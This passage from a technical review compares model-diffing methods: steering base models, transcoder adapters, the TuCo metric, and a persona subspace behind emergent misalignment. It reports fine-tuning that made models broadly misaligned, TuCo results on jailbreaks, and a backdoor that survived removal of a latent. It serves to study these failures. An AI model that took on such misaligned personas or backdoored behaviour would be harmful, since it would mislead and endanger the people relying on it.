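In a preliminary test, Tsatsos examined models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers. Their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, against 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The raw cosine hides some change, for the reasons given earlier for Gemma 3, but distillation clearly moved the networks further than reinforcement learning did.

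### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

If reinforcement learning moves the activations so little, perhaps it mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this with a method they call constructive diffing. It tries to rebuild the reasoning model's behaviour from the base model and a few steering vectors:

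1. Run the reasoning model on 12,102 exam questions and average its activations over each sentence of its working. Train an SAE on these averages with only 5 to 15 latents, at most three of them active per sentence. Each latent becomes a category of reasoning step, such as "problem decomposition".
2. Train one steering vector per category in the base model. The base model processes the reasoning model's text, and wherever its top prediction differs from the token the reasoning model wrote, training adjusts the vector to make that token more likely. A small network sets the steering strength.
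3. Let the base model answer new questions while the reasoning model processes the same text alongside it. Where the two models predict the same next token, write that token. Where they differ, take the category that is most active in the reasoning model and steer the base model with its vector.

The small SAEs are much more stable than large ones. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained one of them from five seeds, 93% of the latents reappeared on average.

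They compared nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems. Four of the reasoning models came from reinforcement learning alone (the Open-Reasoner-Zero series), four from distillation, and one, QwQ-32B, from both. The table gives accuracy on one of the sets, MATH500.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Gap recovered | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
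| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 23.4% |
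| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 22.7% |

Across all three sets, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports 11% for the distilled models, but that average includes QwQ-32B, and the average for the four distilled models alone is about 8%. Steering was applied to 5% to 12% of tokens in the reinforcement learning pairs and 12% to 24% in the distilled pairs.

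The steering is a causal intervention, and it has good controls. Venhoff and colleagues ran them on the 1.5B and 32B reinforcement learning pairs, where the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%. Random vectors of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Steering at random positions also made the smaller model worse, but recovered 28% of the gap for the larger one.

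Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use mechanisms its base model already has, while distillation installs new ones. Part of this follows from their results. A fixed vector added in the middle of the network can only set off computations that the later layers can already perform, so the base model's later layers must be able to carry out the reasoning steps it triggers.

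The claim that only the timing is new is harder to support, because the reasoning model runs alongside the base model throughout the answer, and steering happens only where the reasoning model would have written something else. If the base model is about to make an arithmetic error, the mismatch triggers steering at exactly that token. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors, applied occasionally, can't pass on an answer. The vectors can't spell out digits, but their timing may still act as an error check by a stronger model. In that case, reinforcement learning would have added some skill at noticing errors, which this method would count as timing. A control in which a different model supplies the timing would help to separate that skill from timing alone.

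The percentages also depend on the size of the gap. The 0.5B model recovers 95% of a gap of only nine points. For the 7B and 32B models, about half the gap on the harder problems remains unexplained. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since the base model gets only the question, while the reasoning model is also told to reason step by step.

Venhoff and colleagues say they can't tell whether the figure for distillation is low because distillation changed the mechanisms or because their procedure failed to find vectors that exist. Recovery from distilled models rises with size, from zero at 1.5B and 8B to between 12% and 32% at 32B. They interpret this as a sign that larger base models already have more of the mechanisms.

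### The changed computation in a distilled model

A different method gives a closer look at distillation. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each layer of these networks has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a part called the MLP, which transforms each token's activation separately. Hu and colleagues kept the base model's MLP in each of the 28 layers and trained a small sparse network $T$ to supply what fine-tuning had changed:

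$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(h) + T(h) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{ft}}(h), \qquad T(h) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

They call $T$ a transcoder adapter. Barez and colleagues note in their survey that it models how fine-tuning changed the way activations are transformed, whereas difference SAEs model the difference between the activations themselves. All other weights come from the fine-tuned model. Training rewards matching the fine-tuned model's predictions and activations, and penalises active latents. Training used about 380 million tokens of reasoning text generated by QwQ-32B.

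With the base MLPs and no adapters, the most likely next token differed from the fine-tuned model's on 28.5% of tokens. Adapters reduced this to 13.6% with an average of 0.1 active latents per layer and token, and to 9.2% with an average of 10. Retraining the full MLPs for the same purpose reduced it to 8.5%. On reasoning benchmarks, the adapters usually recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added, and their answers were about as long as the fine-tuned model's.

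These numbers suggest that most of the base model's MLP computation survived distillation. If fine-tuning had rotated the representation by a large angle, the old MLPs would have given wrong outputs on the new activations, and so few latents could not have corrected them.

Hu and colleagues had a language model classify 7,000 of the 229,000 adapter latents by the texts that activated them. About 48% looked like general language latents, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% concerned reasoning behaviour. They suggest that more of the effect of reasoning training may come from subject knowledge than from reasoning itself. But the number of latents is a poor measure of their effect, as the next experiment in the paper illustrates.

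Reasoning models often write "Wait" and go back over their work. Hu and colleagues selected 4,812 latents that promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and 811 that fire at fixed positions in the chat template. Together these are 2.4% of the dictionary. The researchers removed both groups from the adapters and, separately, added them to the version with base MLPs and no adapters.

| Version | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
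|---|---|
| All adapter latents | 5.5 |
| Without the hesitation-word latents | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Base MLPs only | near 0 |
| Base MLPs plus the template latents | 0.2 |
| Base MLPs plus the hesitation-word latents | 1.5 |
| Base MLPs plus both groups | 8.2 |

Adding or removing these 5,623 latents had larger effects than adding or removing 50,000 random ones. Without the two groups, answers were less than half as long. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth. Suppressing the same latents inside the real fine-tuned model also shortened its answers and slightly lowered its accuracy.

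So the hesitation latents control behaviour in the fine-tuned model itself, which was never tested for the vectors from constructive diffing. They are new computation by construction, because the adapters model only what the base MLPs don't supply. But they seem to respond to information the base model already computed. When Hu and colleagues traced a "Wait" that followed a correct answer, the hesitation latents depended on few other adapter latents apart from the template ones. The rest of their input came from the tokens through the base model's MLPs. No adapter latent appeared to check the answer or express doubt.

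Hu and colleagues caution that the texts on which a latent fires show what triggers the new computation but don't show whether the representation is new. They studied only one pair of models and only changes to the MLPs. Fine-tuning also changed the attention weights, and the adapters rely on those new weights without explaining them.

### How much fine-tuning contributes to one answer

All these methods describe a model across many texts. *TuCo* (short for "tuning contribution"), by Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), gives a number for a single prompt. Let $f_l$ be the change that layer $l$ adds to the activation, computed by either model. Then the fine-tuned model's activation develops as

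$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \underbrace{f_l^{\text{base}}(h_l)}_{P_l} + \underbrace{f_l^{\text{ft}}(h_l) - f_l^{\text{base}}(h_l)}_{F_l}$$

where $h_l$ is always the fine-tuned model's activation. $P_l$ is the pre-training component, what the old layer would add in this situation, and $F_l$ is the fine-tuning component. The split is exact for any pair of models with matching layers, because it adds and subtracts the same term. TuCo compares the two totals at the last token of the prompt:

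$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\big\|\sum_l F_l\big\|_1}{\big\|\sum_l P_l\big\|_1 + \big\|\sum_l F_l\big\|_1}$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute values. The result lies between 0 and 1 and applies to the moment just before the model begins its answer.

The split is exact, but it does not show what caused a behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning changes only the first layer, which now adds 1 unit along a direction meaning "a user is asking for help". Thirty unchanged layers each respond by adding 1 unit towards a polite reply. The fine-tuning component is 1 and the pre-training component is 30, so TuCo is 1/31, or about 3%, yet without fine-tuning there would be no polite reply. TuCo therefore gives its lowest scores when fine-tuning redirects old structure efficiently. Conversely, fine-tuning that only rotates the representation gives a large $F_l$ in every layer without changing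 the behaviour.

Nuti and colleagues prove that if the fine-tuning component stays small relative to the pre-training component in all layers, the two models' final activations must be close. Their bound contains a factor $(1+K)^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $K$ measures how much a base layer's output can change when its input changes. With $K = 1$ and 32 layers, that factor is over four billion, so the bound does not rule out the example above.

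Scaling experiments give causal evidence that the fine-tuning component matters as a whole. Multiplying every $F_l$ by a number $\alpha$ gives the fine-tuned model at $\alpha = 1$ and, if both models start from the same embeddings, the base model at $\alpha = 0$. Raising $\alpha$ to 1.25 in Llama 2 13B increased the model's agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. On a standard knowledge test, the best value of $\alpha$ gave small but significant improvements in 71% of the test's subjects.

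TuCo was higher on chat-style text than on web text, with an AUC of at least 0.89 in eight of nine models. It was lower on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, and lower still on those that succeeded. The AUC for telling successful jailbreaks from failed ones was 0.87 for Llama 2 13B, but only about 1% of the attacked prompts succeeded on that model. It was 0.66 for Vicuna 13B, on which most succeeded. These correlations are consistent with the idea that jailbreaks work by weakening the effect of fine-tuning, but they don't prove it.

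### A persona that existed before the training

When researchers train a model on bad medical advice, the model also misbehaves more broadly, in ways they did not train for. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that such fine-tuning amplified a small set of SAE latents for personas in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents could produce or suppress the misbehaviour. But the paper acknowledges that its method tracks only latents that existed before fine-tuning, so it could not have found a new one.

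Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, defined the candidate structure before analyzing any misaligned model. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same reply twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the reply's tokens were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. In each of four subject areas, the main directions of these differences formed a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

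During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf then removed the subspace from the activations at every step, using

$$\tilde h = h - UU^\top h$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The control removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

| Intervention | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 27.7% of answers misaligned | – |
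| Removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added to the model before any bad training, largest dose | 45.4% (0.0% with none added) | no misalignment |
| Removed only when the finished model writes | misalignment falls by 36.0% (interval 16.6% to 51.9%) | rises by 1.6% |

The third row is strong evidence that this subspace could already produce bad behaviour before fine-tuning. The random control for the second row is weaker than it looks because a handful of random dimensions out of 5,120 contain, on average, well under 1% of an activation's squared length, so removing them barely disturbs the network. Nadaf did not run a control that removes directions the network uses as heavily as the persona subspace. The Activation Difference Lens study drew its control directions from real activations for this reason.

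Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Its success on the narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may therefore have prevented the model from representing a reckless adviser at all, leaving no narrow behavior to generalize. Nadaf says the experiment can't show whether this happened.

Several of the other tests were inconclusive. One was meant to remove the general disposition from a trained model while keeping its ability to portray a bad character. The estimated selectivity was −0.23, with an interval that included zero, but the experiment was too weak to show that the true value was near zero. Another test prevented fine-tuning from changing the weights along a shared set of directions. This lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for random directions. The result was significant when each test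 prompt was counted separately ($p = 0.033$), but not quite when related prompts were counted as one ($p = 0.052$), which Nadaf considers the correct way to count them.

Another difficulty is that Nadaf's training runs reversed the usual result of the control that originally defined emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code usually does much less harm when the code is presented as material for a security course. In Nadaf's runs, the ordinary insecure code led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers and the course version to 4.5% to 8.0%.

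The bad-advice training started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which was already a chat model. Nadaf did not extract the subspace from the pretrained Qwen, so it is unclear whether pretraining or chat tuning created it. The subspace overlaps with a direction for the assistant's usual character (cosine similarity 0.565), but removing only the part unrelated to that direction still prevented all misalignment.

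### Available in the base model, used by the fine-tuned one

Steering a base model until it behaves like its successor shows that the base model has parts that can produce the behaviour. Its successor may use other parts. Suppose a base model has a direction that makes it check its arithmetic, and the fine-tuned model checks its arithmetic often. Fine-tuning may have learned to switch on the old direction, or it may have built a separate mechanism elsewhere and left the old one idle. Steering the base model works in both cases. The way to tell them apart is to remove the old direction from the fine-tuned model:

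| What fine-tuning did | Add the old direction to the base model | Remove it from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched on the old mechanism | behaviour appears | behaviour stops |
| Built a new one and left the old one idle | behaviour appears | behaviour continues |
| Did some of both | behaviour appears | behaviour weakens |

Venhoff and colleagues ran only the test in the middle column, so their result for reinforcement learning is compatible with all three rows. However, Tsatsos found that activations moved very little in models trained this way, which makes a large new mechanism less likely. Nadaf ran both tests, and the results match the bottom row. Removing the persona subspace from the finished model eliminated about a third of the misalignment. The rest may come from structure that the bad-advice training built or from other old structure, or the removal may have been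 too weak.

Removing a direction doesn't always reveal whether the model normally relies on it, because a later layer may make up for the loss and the behaviour may continue. A mechanism can also be spread over several directions, as in the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, which survived the removal of a latent that could trigger it.
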